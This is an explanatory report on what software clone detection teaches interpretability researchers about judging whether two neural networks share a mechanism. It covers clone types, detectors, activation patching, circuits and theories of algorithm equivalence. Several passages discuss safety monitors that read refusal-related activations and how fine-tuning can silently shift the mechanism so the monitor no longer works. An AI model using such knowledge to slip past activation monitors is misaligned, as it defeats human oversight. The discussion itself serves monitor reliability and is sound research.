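# What software clone detection teaches about judging when two neural networks share a mechanism

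## The basics of code clones and neural circuits

Clone detection is the branch of software engineering that finds pieces of code that match exactly or nearly. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying its internal parts. Both fields have to decide when two things that look different are the same underneath. Software engineers have worked on this question for about three decades. Interpretability researchers face it when they ask whether two networks solve a task by the same *mechanism*, meaning the algorithm a network uses for the task together with the parts and connections that carry it out.

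Interpretability researchers have already compared their work to recovering the algorithms of a compiled program (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*). This report extends that comparison to clone detection, but the extension is an analogy, not a result from either field.

### Four types of clone

Code clones are pieces of code that are similar "according to some definition of similarity", a wording that *The Vision of Software Clone Management* (2020) takes from Ira Baxter. Researchers still disagree about the definition, but most of them sort clones into the same four types. The short Python procedure below, which adds up a list of prices, can serve as the original to compare clones with.

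```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for p in prices:
        result = result + p
    return result
```

A Type-1 clone is identical but for layout and comments. Developers make one whenever they paste code somewhere else and tidy it to fit.

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0      # nothing added yet

    for p in prices:
        result = result + p
    return result
```

A Type-2 clone may also differ in names and literal values.

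```python
def add_up(scores):
    s = 0
    for x in scores:
        s = s + x
    return s
```

This version still computes a sum, but the definition does not require that. Changing `s = 0` to `s = 100` produces a Type-2 clone of the original that returns the wrong total. Svajlenko and Roy (2020) point out in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* that two fragments can have identical structure and no meaning in common, for instance when every name in them is different, including the names of the methods they call.

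In a Type-3 clone, someone has added, changed or removed statements. Here the procedure skips missing entries:

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p is None:
            continue
        result = result + p
    return result
```

How much a clone can be edited and still count as a clone is a matter of convention. *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes one common score, the share of lines that stayed the same. Five of the seven lines above (71 percent) come from the original, so a detector with a 70 percent threshold would report the pair, but one with an 80 percent threshold would not.

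A Type-4 clone, or semantic clone, has the same functionality as the original but different syntax. The following version has no loop. It adds the first price to the total of the rest, which it gets by calling itself.

```python
def total(prices):
    if not prices:
        return 0
    return prices[0] + total(prices[1:])
```

Both versions perform one addition per price, so a reader could fairly say that they work alike. That is harder to say of a Type-4 example from Li and colleagues. The original adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n* in a loop, while its clone returns *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which takes the same three arithmetic steps however large *n* is. The two programs produce the same outputs using different algorithms. Svajlenko and Roy leave open whether two sorting procedures that use different algorithms should count as Type-4 clones. This question is central for neural networks, because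 two networks can give the same answers through different mechanisms.

### How a detector works

Nobody knows in advance which fragments of a program recur, so a clone detector must in principle compare every fragment with every other. Most of its design goes into reducing the computation this takes. *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research* (Roy and Cordy, 2007) describes the usual stages.

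The detector first removes code that would only add noise, such as long tables of starting values or machine-generated code. It splits the rest into units, which can be files, classes, methods, blocks or single statements. It then normalises the units, which means rewriting them to remove unimportant differences. This typically involves deleting comments, imposing one standard layout and replacing every name with the same placeholder.

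The next step is to choose which form of the code to compare. The simplest detectors compare lines of text, so they can miss a clone if a line break has moved or a variable has been renamed. Others compare tokens, the smallest units a compiler reads in source code, such as names, numbers and operators. In the original procedure, the line `result = result + p` has five tokens, and replacing the names with placeholders turns it into `id = id + id`. The corresponding line of the Type-2 clone, `s = s + x`, becomes the same sequence, so the two lines now match exactly.

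A third group of detectors builds an abstract syntax tree (AST), which shows how a program's statements and expressions nest. The same line becomes an assignment with two branches, one for the name that receives the value and one for an addition, which has two branches of its own. Clones then appear as similar subtrees. Other detectors build a program dependence graph (PDG), whose nodes are statements and whose edges show which statements supply data to others or decide whether they run. In `total`, one edge leads to the addition from `result = 0`, which supplies a value it uses, and another from the `for` line, which decides whether and how often it runs. If a programmer swaps two statements that do not depend on each other, the text, tokens and tree all change, but the graph does not. *Scenario-Based Comparison of Clone Detection Techniques* (Roy and Cordy, 2008) lists the graph-based tools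 as the slowest, with running times that can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the program.

After matching, the detector converts the matches back to file names and line numbers, and a filter, a person or both remove the false ones. Some matches are real but useless. For example, the last line of one method and the first lines of the next can match a similar sequence in another file, token for token, because many methods end and begin alike. Very short matches are also mostly accidental, and Svajlenko and Roy give 6 to 15 lines, or 30 to 100 tokens, as typical minimum sizes.

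Some newer tools use a language model for part of the judgement. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (2025) distinguishes older tools, which compare a similarity score with a threshold, from detectors that prompt a model to say whether two fragments are clones. It adds the requirement that a detector give the same verdict when run again on the same pair, which threshold-based tools did automatically.

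### Why people look for clones

Copied code usually makes up 7 to 24 percent of a software system, and in some systems half, according to Roy and Cordy's *Benchmarks for Software Clone Detection*. The oldest reason for tracking it is maintenance, since a change to one copy may have to be made in all the others. It is less clear whether cloning does more harm than good. Roy and Cordy's 2007 survey cites a study of five open-source systems in which about half of the changes to groups of clones were inconsistent. But it also reports that the maintainers of large financial systems copy code on purpose, because the old code is well tested and a fix to shared code could break whatever depends on it.

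Copied bugs are the strongest reason to detect clones. *VulCoCo* (Bui, Tun and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in `file`, a utility that identifies file types, that enlarged a block of memory without checking whether the requested size was too big for the machine to represent. Their tool found a copy in radare2, a toolkit for analysing programs. The copy had new names and formatting but the same flaw, and earlier detectors had missed it because of those small edits. The team sent 400 proposed repairs to 284 open-source projects, whose maintainers accepted 75. Fifteen of the finds became new entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

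Bui and colleagues also distinguish a flawed procedure from its repaired version, a distinction that will matter for networks. The two are clones by any of the usual definitions, but only the flawed one is dangerous. In the font library FreeType, the flawed code checked whether *a* + 8*c* was greater than *s*, and the repair checks whether *c* is greater than (*s* − *a*)/8. The two tests are nearly the same mathematically, but on a real machine the first sum can exceed the largest integer available and wrap round to a small number, so that the check passes when it should fail. An engineer can use similarity to decide where to look for the flaw, but someone still has to establish that the flaw is there. The search can also miss flaws. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) studied vulnerabilities that needed several patches because similar code elsewhere remained exposed, and on these cases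 the detection rate of one tool, FIRE, fell from 90 to about 52 percent.

Teachers and courts also use clone detection as evidence of plagiarism or theft, and security analysts use it to link one piece of malicious software to another. In these cases, the person who copied the code has a motive to disguise it. Li and colleagues, who study whether a language model's training data included a given piece of code, observe that a data collector can evade a test for exact copies just by reformatting the code.

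### Inside a language model

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called *weights*, come from training and stay fixed afterward. The intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input are its *activations*. The weights resemble the text of a program, and the activations resemble the values of its variables while it runs.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into text tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four text tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each text token becomes a list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises step by step. The *residual stream* is this changing list at one position in the text.

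Each layer has two kinds of parts. An *attention head* moves information between positions. It reads the residual stream only at its own and earlier positions, and adds what it extracts to the stream at its own position. An *MLP (multilayer perceptron) block* transforms the stream at one position at a time. Because every part reads from the stream and adds its output back, a head in an early layer can directly influence any later part. Researchers therefore draw the network as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge wherever one part can read another's output. Bayat Makou and colleagues count 80,581 edges in Pythia-410M, a small open model with 384 attention heads.

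A *feature* is a direction or pattern in a network's activations that represents something identifiable, such as the fact that a name has already appeared in the sentence. A feature may not correspond to a single head or block, because one part can carry many features and several parts can contribute to the same feature.

The *seed* is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, including the initial weights and usually the order of the training examples. Networks with different seeds are trained independently, even if everything else about the runs is the same. The closest equivalent in software is two programmers working from the same specification without seeing each other's code. A *fine-tune* is a model made by training an existing model further. It resembles a program that began as a copy and was then edited.

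### Finding a circuit

The right continuation of the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification and have studied it mainly in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model gets roughly 80 percent of such prompts right. To learn which parts of the model produce the answer, researchers use *activation patching*, in which they replace a component's activation with one from another run and measure the change in the output. Under the procedure in Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), an experiment on this prompt would go as follows.

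1. Run the model on the prompt above, the clean prompt, and save all the activations.
2. Write a corrupted prompt that differs in one word, so that Mary is the one who gives the drink and the right answer becomes "John". Run the model on it.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one attention head with the activation saved from the clean run.
4. See how far the model's preference moves from "John" back towards "Mary".
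5. Repeat for every other head.

A convenient measure is the difference *d* between the model's score for "Mary" and its score for "John". The share of the behaviour that a patch restores is then

(*d* patched − *d* corrupted) / (*d* clean − *d* corrupted).

If *d* is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, a patch that raises *d* from −3 to 0 restores half of the behaviour.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines what a patching experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that if the corrupted prompt keeps the grammar but replaces the names with Alice and Bob, patching locates where the model represents the names. It doesn't detect parts that matter equally to both prompts, such as any that recognize the text as English.

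The direction of patching also matters. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a part is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, and patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the part is *necessary* to maintain it. The two tests can give different results. If a result depends on parts A and B together, restoring A alone achieves nothing because B is still corrupted, while corrupting A alone breaks the result. If either part is enough, restoring A works and corrupting A has no effect, because B still produces the result. GPT-2 small contains cases of this second kind. When researchers knock out a head that supplies the name, a backup head that had been contributing little partly replaces it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups compensated for about 70 percent of the loss, so that an important head showed less than a third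 of its real effect.

Researchers use many such experiments to assemble a *circuit*, a subgraph of the network's components and connections that recovers most of its performance on a task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a circuit for the John-and-Mary task that contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, the "S-inhibition heads" (S stands for subject) use this to steer attention away from the repeated name, and the "name-mover heads" copy the remaining name into the output. Researchers can check such a circuit by corrupting everything outside it and seeing whether the model still answers correctly. Wang and colleagues' tests supported their explanation but also exposed gaps in it.

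Finding that circuit took a lot of manual work, and later programs automate the search. One of them, ACDC, goes through the graph's edges one at a time. It replaces each edge's signal with the value from the corrupted run and permanently deletes the edge if the model's output distribution changes by less than a set threshold. Bayat Makou and colleagues applied ACDC to a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence like A B C D, then other material, then A B C, and must produce D. In Pythia-410M, about 4 percent of the edges remained. Repeated searches on fresh examples kept different edges, but the resulting circuits did the same job, so a circuit is better understood as one adequate description of a mechanism than as the mechanism itself.

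### Why it matters whether two models share a mechanism

If two models share a mechanism, an explanation or safety check made on one may hold for the other. Suppose a developer has found the parts that make a model refuse dangerous requests and has built a monitor that reads their activations. A customer then fine-tunes the model. If the refusals still come from the same parts working in the same way, the monitor will probably keep working. If the fine-tuned model refuses through a different mechanism, the monitor reads the wrong activations, and ordinary conversations with the model may not reveal the problem.

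Repeating the whole analysis for every new version would avoid the question, but it would take a lot of computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU hours to extract 75 circuits for one simple task from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. Still, the FreeType repair is a reason not to rely on resemblance alone. A fine-tuned model can be almost identical to its parent and differ in exactly what the check tested.

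### Where networks differ from source code

Three differences limit what software methods can offer here.

- **Networks contain no author's names.** Programmers choose names that hint at purpose, and one detector in Roy and Cordy's survey compares nothing except names and comments. A network's heads have only a layer and a number. "Name-mover" is a label that researchers attached after their experiments, and the seventh head of a layer in one network has no particular relation to the seventh head of that layer in a network from another seed.

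- **Networks have no grammar.** A parser can say where a method starts and stops, which lets a detector discard a match that straddles two methods. The design of a transformer marks off layers, heads and blocks, but nothing in it marks where one mechanism ends and the next begins. Researchers draw that boundary themselves, and Bayat Makou and colleagues note that the circuit they get depends on how they define the graph, select its edges and measure success.

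- **One part of a network can serve several tasks at once.** A program may call one procedure from many places, but the code it runs is written out and a reader can inspect it apart from its callers. In GPT-2 Medium, according to work that Bayat Makou and colleagues cite, the circuit for the John-and-Mary task shares about 78 percent of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about the colours of objects. Other work they cite found that a single name-mover head can carry quite different signals when the wording of the prompt changes. Two heads that match on one task may therefore still do different things on the next.

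## Deciding which kind of sameness is in question

Two programs can be the same in lineage, function or algorithm, and each can hold without the others. They share a lineage if one was copied and modified from the other, or if both were copied and modified from a common ancestor. They share a function if they give the same output for every input. They share an algorithm if they reach their output by the same method.

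Two programs can share a function, an algorithm or a lineage without sharing all three. In *Galois Theory of Algorithms*, Yanofsky (2010) imagines two programmers, Ann and Bob, who each write a version of mergesort, which splits a list in two, sorts the halves and merges them. If neither has seen the other's code, their programs share a function and an algorithm but not a lineage. Quicksort has the same function as mergesort but a different algorithm, because it moves the small items to one side of a chosen item and the large ones to the other, then repeats this on each side. If Bob copies Ann's program and flips one comparison so that it sorts in descending order, the two programs share a lineage and arguably an algorithm, but not a function. If he instead keeps the comparison as it was and rewrites the copy bit by bit until it is a quicksort, the programs share a lineage and a function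 but not an algorithm.

### The same questions for networks

People can build networks that share a function but not an algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hand-coded six transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. Four of them sort the list and compare it with the right sequence. The other two look for duplicates, since a list of ten with no duplicates must contain every number.

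Training can produce such differences too, and ordinary tests may miss them. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained 75 small transformers on artificial documents. Each document gives an old value for some item several times and then a new value once, and the model has to report the new one. Taking the latest value always works, and so does taking the rarest. All 75 models reached at least 99.9 percent accuracy. To find out which rule the models used, Liao and Liang edited the documents so that the old value became the rare one, while the new value still came last. They then measured whether the edit pushed a model's probabilities towards the old value, as it would if the model used the rarity rule. In one setting it did so for 98 percent of documents under one random seed, 48 percent under another and 10 percent under a third. This percentage differed between seeds by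 more than 30 points in 13 of the 25 settings.

Liao and Liang do not say which rule any one model follows, because other mechanisms could respond to the edit in the same way. But the seeds clearly differ in how repetition affects their answers. They also differ in function if the edited documents count as inputs, so a claim that two networks have the same function is incomplete without the inputs it covers.

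A fine-tuned model shares its parent's lineage by definition, but it may not keep the parent's algorithm. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B through fine-tuning. The important components changed substantially, even when the model had perfect accuracy on the task before fine-tuning. This shows that different components came to perform the task, but they could still be carrying out the old algorithm, just as a program's algorithm stays the same when someone moves a procedure to another file.

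One of Liao and Liang's runs comes closer to a change of method. Its circuit for looking up values formed at around step 4,600, and its response to the edit reversed at around step 12,000, with no change in accuracy. This was a single training run, not a fine-tune, but the later network descends from the earlier one just as a fine-tuned model descends from its base. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) summarises several studies in which later training mostly reused or strengthened existing circuits, and one in which training on pairs of better and worse answers left an old ability in place but bypassed it. An auditor who looked only for the old circuit in that model would find it intact and might wrongly conclude that the model still relied on it.

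### What clone researchers left open

Clone researchers never settled which of these questions they were asking. In *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025) compare the clone definitions of Carter and colleagues (1993) with those of Roy and colleagues (2009). Carter's group defined a Type-3 clone as code with small changes that adapt it to a new function, so it must differ in function from the original. Roy's group defined it as a copied fragment with changed, added or removed statements, which means the two fragments must share an origin.

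The definitions of Type 4 also conflict. In 1993, Carter's group required identical functionality, which may arise because the second programmer did not know that the first version existed. In 2009, Roy's group required the same computation in different syntax. If two programmers independently write the same three-line loop, the pair is a Type-4 clone under the 1993 definition but not under the 2009 one. "Same computation" could mean either the same function or the same algorithm. The 2009 definition of Type 3 also sets no limit on the number of edited statements, so the boundary between Type 3 and Type 4 is unclear. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul conclude that even the four types have no generally accepted definitions.

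This ambiguity has caused practical problems. BigCloneBench, a large collection of Java clones, defines Type-4 clones as dissimilar code with the same functionality. But its judges only checked whether each method performed a given task, such as copying a file, and any two methods that performed it counted as a true pair, whatever else they did. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul estimate that about 94 percent of the pairs in the part of the collection they sampled differ in overall functionality. Interpretability researchers could make a similar mistake if they found the same kind of attention head in two models and concluded that the models solve a task in the same way.

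### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even researchers who agree to compare functions have no general test for whether two programs compute the same one. Under Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, no program can always correctly determine whether an arbitrary program's function has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem covers the property of computing the same function as program A, because some programs have it and others don't.

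No program can correctly decide, for every pair of programs, whether they have the same function. For any program P and input *x*, we can write a new program that runs P on *x*, discards the result and returns 0. P stops on *x* if and only if this new program has the same function as one that just returns 0. A perfect test for sameness of function could therefore determine whether any program stops on any input, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

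The theorem rules out a method that works for every pair of programs. Researchers can still prove that a particular pair is equivalent, often easily if the programs are short. The theorem also depends on programs being able to accept unlimited inputs and run forever. One pass through a transformer always ends after a fixed number of operations, and a transformer with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length has finitely many possible inputs. In principle, a researcher can run two such networks on every input and compare the outputs.

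Checking every possible input is practical for some tasks but not others. Sun and Toneva's number-checking task has 10¹⁰ possible lists, which a computer could get through. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts. For language models, then, comparing functions is decidable but takes too much computation.

Even exhaustive testing would not show whether the networks use the same algorithm, as the sorting and duplicate-finding transformers illustrate. Networks trained from different seeds also almost never produce exactly the same probabilities, so the researcher must either compare only the top answers or decide how large a difference to tolerate.

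### Why similarity does not carry along a chain

A relation that tolerates small differences may not be an equivalence relation. An equivalence relation holds between everything and itself, holds in both directions, and is transitive, meaning that if A is related to B and B to C, then A is related to C. It therefore divides things into groups that don't overlap. Koschke (2007), in *Software Clone Detection*, lists Types 1, 2 and 4 as equivalence relations but leaves out Type 3.

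Types 1, 2 and 4 qualify because each is defined by an exact match. For Types 1 and 2 the normalised code must match, and for Type 4 the function the code computes must match. If A matches B exactly and B matches C exactly, then A matches C exactly. Type 4 qualifies only if clones are not required to differ in syntax, because under that requirement a program could not be a clone of itself.

Whether two pieces of code count as Type 3 clones depends on a similarity threshold. If B is a copy of a ten-line procedure A with two lines replaced, and C is a copy of B with two other lines replaced, then A and B share eight lines, as do B and C, but A and C share only six. A detector with a 70 percent threshold reports A and B as clones, and B and C, but not A and C.

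A programmer can turn any program into any other by changing one line at a time. If a relation counted any two programs that differ by one line as clones, and were also transitive, it would make all programs clones of each other, and a better threshold would not help.

A chain of fine-tuned models can have the same problem. If a circuit has 100 edges and each of five rounds of fine-tuning replaces ten of the original edges, every model shares 90 percent of its circuit with the model before it, but the last shares only half with the first. These numbers are invented, but models do lose parts of their original circuits during fine-tuning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, with reinforcement learning, which trains it on rewards. Models kept less of the base model's circuit as their scores on the new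 task rose, and the decline was steeper with supervised fine-tuning. At peak performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had preserved 15.8 percentage points more of the circuit.

A copy of a copy still descends from the original, so a tenth-generation fine-tune is a descendant of the first model. But finding that each version is similar to the one before it would not show that the tenth still uses the first model's mechanism. A developer who tested a safety monitor on the first model needs to compare each later version directly with that model.

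### Can anyone define "the same algorithm"?

Type 2 is too narrow for comparing algorithms, and Type 4 is too broad. The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise equivalence relation between these extremes, under which two programs are equivalent exactly when they express the same algorithm. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no such relation exists.

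The first difficulty Blass and colleagues raise is that competent people disagree about whether two algorithms are the same. Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides two given numbers. The usual modern version repeatedly replaces the larger number with the remainder after dividing it by the smaller. Starting from 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and takes four subtractions to get from 48 and 18 to 6 and 6. Most mathematicians call both versions Euclid's algorithm, but there are reasons to count them as different: the subtraction version is slower, and a child who has not learned division can carry it out. Blass and colleagues add that the difference can disappear at a lower level of description. On a simple machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural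 way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so both versions may become the same program.

Whether two algorithms count as the same also depends on what a person wants to do with them. Suppose the output of one program is the input of another. A programmer can store the whole intermediate result, or can save memory by recomputing each character whenever the second program needs it. These are importantly different algorithms on a machine with little memory, but if time and memory are plentiful, the choice between them is an implementation detail.

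Even one person with one purpose may not have an equivalence relation in mind when judging whether two algorithms are the same. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and then merging the stacks in pairs. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper and insertion sort if a single stack holds them all, and everyone counts those as different algorithms. Yet making the stacks slightly larger hardly seems to change the method, so a series of negligible changes leads from one algorithm to the other.

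These examples are not a proof, and a cleverer definition might handle them. Dean (2016), in *Algorithms and the mathematical foundations of computer science*, examines the most promising candidate, proposed by the computer scientist Robin Milner. Under this definition, two programs would express the same algorithm if each could simulate the other, performing the same important steps in the same order. It is hard to decide which steps are important. If every machine step counts, two implementations of one algorithm that store their data differently will usually fail to match, while if only the first and last states count, all programs that compute the same function will match. Dean argues that the only way to choose the right level between these extremes is to decide beforehand which programs implement the same algorithm, which is what the definition was supposed to determine.

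The best reply is to choose a precise relation for each purpose instead of looking for a single one. Blass and colleagues themselves expect useful notions of sameness to depend on purpose. Yanofsky, whose earlier work they had criticised, accepts that the choice is subjective and studies the range of possible choices for a limited class of programs. They range from treating every program as its own algorithm to treating all programs that compute the same function as one algorithm. Each choice in between gives the resulting set of algorithms its own mathematical structure.

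Lessard and Udell (2025), in *Algebraic characterization of equivalence between oracle-based iterative algorithms*, show that the approach can work in practice. They study methods that search for the minimum of a function *f* by repeatedly asking a subroutine, called an oracle, for information such as the slope of *f* at some point. Their main definition treats two methods as equivalent if, from suitable starting points, they send the oracle the same sequence of queries. One of their examples updates a number *x* by the rule

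*x* ← *x* · exp(−⅕ *f*′(log *x*)).

This looks unlike ordinary gradient descent, which takes a step down the slope. But the method queries the slope at *y* = log *x*, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

*y* ← *y* − ⅕ *f*′(*y*),

which is gradient descent with a step size of ⅕. Other pairs of methods look alike on the page and are not equivalent. Lessard and Udell wrote software that checks such cases automatically.

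Their success depends on studying a narrow class of methods in which everyone can see what counts as a query. An exact relation also has to draw lines that may seem arbitrary, like a rule that made mergesort a new algorithm whenever the stacks grew by one paper. A network has no ready-made queries, so researchers must choose which internal signals to compare and in how much detail. Sun and Toneva make this choice explicit by defining interpretive equivalence relative to a chosen level of abstraction. Two researchers who choose different levels can disagree about whether two networks share an algorithm without either making a mistake.

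### Five ways in which circuits can correspond

Interpretability researchers can at least say in what respect two circuits match. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five "axes of correspondence" for parts of different models:

- *functional*: the parts do the same job, wherever they are;
- *positional*: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth;
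- *developmental*: they appear at a similar point in training;
- *relational*: they interact with other parts in the same way, for example by reading the output of the same kind of head;
- *configurational*: their weights or activations occupy a similar region or form a similar geometric structure.

Trott tested two of these axes, the positional and the developmental, on *1-back heads*, attention heads that attend mainly to the text token just before the current one. The models were Pythia networks of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each. Trott ran them on English stories at 16 points in training and calculated each head's average attention to the preceding text token:

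*R* = [*A*(2, 1) + *A*(3, 2) + … + *A*(*n*, *n* − 1)] / (*n* − 1),

where *A*(*i*, *j*) is the share of its attention that the head gives to text token *j* when processing text token *i*, and *n* is the length of the sentence. A head that always attended to the preceding text token would score 1.

The timing of the heads was much more consistent than their position. In all four sizes, they emerged at around step 1,000, after the model had processed about 2 billion tokens. Trott plotted the highest score in each network during training, and the curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores. But in the smallest model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 under some seeds and layer 4 under others, and their position showed little consistency across sizes.

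The high correlations are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they look, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. In Liao and Liang's experiment, models trained from different seeds abandoned an early shortcut at about the same time but later responded to repetition differently, so networks can evidently develop on the same schedule and still end up using different rules.

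Trott considers several objections. One is that interpretability should describe individual models and need not generalise. Trott replies that most researchers in the field are looking for general findings, and that their work would be much harder if they had to explain every model separately. Another objection is that automated tools will soon find circuits in any model on demand. Trott argues that researchers would then have a mass of separate results and would need a vocabulary for describing how those results resemble each other. A third is that 1-back heads are too simple and the Pythia models too alike. Trott answers that the study was meant as an easy first case, in which generalisation ought to succeed if it can succeed anywhere.

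The most important objection is that the functional axis is enough, because two parts correspond if they do the same job. Trott largely agrees, calling functional correspondence the minimum standard and probably the only strict requirement, with the other axes adding confidence and detail. The case study does not yet show that the heads correspond by that standard because, as Trott acknowledges, it measured where the heads attend and not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

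### Matching the evidence to the purpose

Anyone who compares two models should therefore first decide what the answer will be used for. The pairings below follow from the arguments above and are not an established standard. The first row uses the software term *birthmark*, which means a property that should stay the same when a program is rewritten but differ between programs written independently.

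| Purpose of the comparison | Sameness it needs | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether someone copied a model | Lineage | Training records, or a birthmark that survives further training and that independently trained models lack |
| Replace one model with another in a product | Function, on the inputs the product will receive | Matching outputs on those inputs, including rare ones |
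| Check whether a known flaw is also present in another model | Function, on the inputs that trigger the flaw | A direct test for the flaw, with similarity used only to choose which models to test |
| Apply an explanation of one model to a model from another seed | Algorithm, at a stated level of detail | Matching intermediate steps, and matching responses when researchers alter inputs or activations |
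| Keep using a monitor that reads certain activations after a fine-tune | Algorithm and the parts that carry it out | Experiments on those parts in both the fine-tune and the model on which the developer tested the monitor |

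## Removing differences that do not matter

After deciding which kind of sameness to look for, an engineer normalises the code, which means removing differences that do not affect it. Too little normalisation makes a detector miss copies with trivial edits, while too much makes it match unrelated code. Normalisation matters even more for networks than for programs, because one can change most of a network's weights without changing any of its outputs.

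### Layout and names

Ducasse, Nierstrasz and Rieger (2005), in *On the effectiveness of clone detection by string matching*, describe a deliberately simple detector. It deletes comments, white space and the marks that separate statements, so the C line `static int stat=0;` becomes `staticintstat=0`. Then it looks for runs of identical lines. Adapting it to a new programming language never took them more than 45 minutes.

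An optional second stage replaces parts of the code with placeholders. Every variable name becomes `p`, every whole number `1`, every string `"..."` and every function name `foo`. A copy with new names now matches the original, but so does some code that shares only the original's grammar. Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and Clark (2018), in *A Comparison of Code Similarity Analysers*, describe a detector that replaces every word with the letter W. The statements `int x = 0;` and `String s = "Hi";` then both become `W W = W;`, though all they have in common is that they create a variable and give it a value, which is a number in the first and text in the second.

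Ducasse and colleagues measured how placeholders affect *recall*, the share of known clones that a detector finds, and *precision*, the share of its reports that are real clones. In WELTAB, a program of about 10,000 lines, using all the placeholders raised recall from 78 to 95 percent but lowered precision from 94 to 70 percent. In COOK, which has about 47,000 lines, precision fell from 42 to 11.5 percent, so roughly eight out of nine reports were false. COOK's programmers put each argument of a function on its own line, and those lines all look the same once every name is replaced with `p`.

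Replacing function names had the worst trade-off. In WELTAB, it revealed no additional clones and lowered precision by about 3 points. Code that calls `open(p)` should not match code that calls `delete(p)`.

### Consistent renaming

Placeholders also hide whether two names are the same. The statement `result = result + p` adds to a running total and `p = result + result` doubles a number, but both become `id = id + id`.

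*On Finding Duplication and Near-Duplication in Large Software Systems* (Baker, 1995) offered a stricter rule. Two sections of code are a *parameterised match* if a one-to-one renaming turns the first into the second. In Baker's example from the X Window System, one fragment becomes the other if `pfi` changes to `pfh`, `lbearing` to `left` and `rbearing` to `right` wherever they occur.

Trying every possible renaming would take far too long, so Baker's program, dup, uses an encoding that makes the search unnecessary. It replaces the first occurrence of each name with 0, and each later occurrence with the distance back to the previous one. If every name and operator counts as one step, the encoding works like this:

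| Statement | Encoding |
|---|---|
| `result = result + p` | `0 = 2 + 0` |
| `s = s + x` | `0 = 2 + 0` |
| `p = result + result` | `0 = 0 + 2` |

Two pieces of code match if and only if their encodings are identical. *Set Parameterized Matching via Multi-Layer Hashing* (2026) still treats this as a key observation. In one file of 1,761 lines, dup found 18 exact matches covering 24 percent of the file and 87 parameterised matches covering 85 percent.

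*Exact Distances for Parameterized String Matching with Mismatches* (2024) points out that if a programmer forgets to rename a single occurrence, the copy no longer matches under this rule, and an exact test can't tell it from unrelated code. The paper instead counts the fewest positions that must be ignored for the rest to match.

Ducasse and colleagues found inconsistent renamings in about 20 percent of the clones that a human judge had confirmed in WELTAB and COOK. A detector that required consistent renaming would have rejected these clones, while removing less than 10 percent of the candidates in either program. A maintainer might want to know about the rejected clones, because a forgotten renaming may be a bug.

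### Compiling and decompiling

A compiler removes many superficial differences between programs as a side effect. The Java compiler turns source code into bytecode, a list of simple instructions. The names of local variables disappear, and `for` loops and `while` loops both become tests and jumps. A decompiler then rebuilds source code from the bytecode, using its own names and loop styles. If two programs differed only in such details, their decompiled versions should look alike.

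Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues tested this idea on 30 similarity tools, including clone detectors, plagiarism detectors, file compressors and general text-matching programs. They started with ten short Java programs, such as a bubble sort and a Tower of Hanoi game, and made nine altered versions of each. They used Artifice to change names, loops and assignments in the source code, and ProGuard to change names and merge methods in the bytecode. Two decompilers, Krakatau and Procyon, turned the bytecode back into source code in different styles.

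This produced 100 files. Each tool compared every file with every file, including itself, for 10,000 comparisons. In 1,000 of these, both files came from the same original, and the team knew the right answer for every comparison. The team then compiled and decompiled all the files and ran the tools again.

One of the ten programs builds magic squares. Artifice had renamed its variables and replaced its `for` loops with `while` loops. After compilation and decompilation with Krakatau, the central line of the two versions was almost the same:

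```java
this.square[i0][i1] = 0;    // from the original
this.f00[i0][i1] = 0;       // from the altered copy
```

Only the name of the array still differs, because it belongs to the whole class and Java keeps such names in the bytecode.

Every tool improved with either decompiler, and three made no mistakes with Krakatau. The table gives the number of wrong answers out of 10,000 for those three and for CCFinderX, the best tool on the unprocessed files.

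| Tool | Unprocessed | After Krakatau | After Procyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simian | 315 | 0 | 78 |
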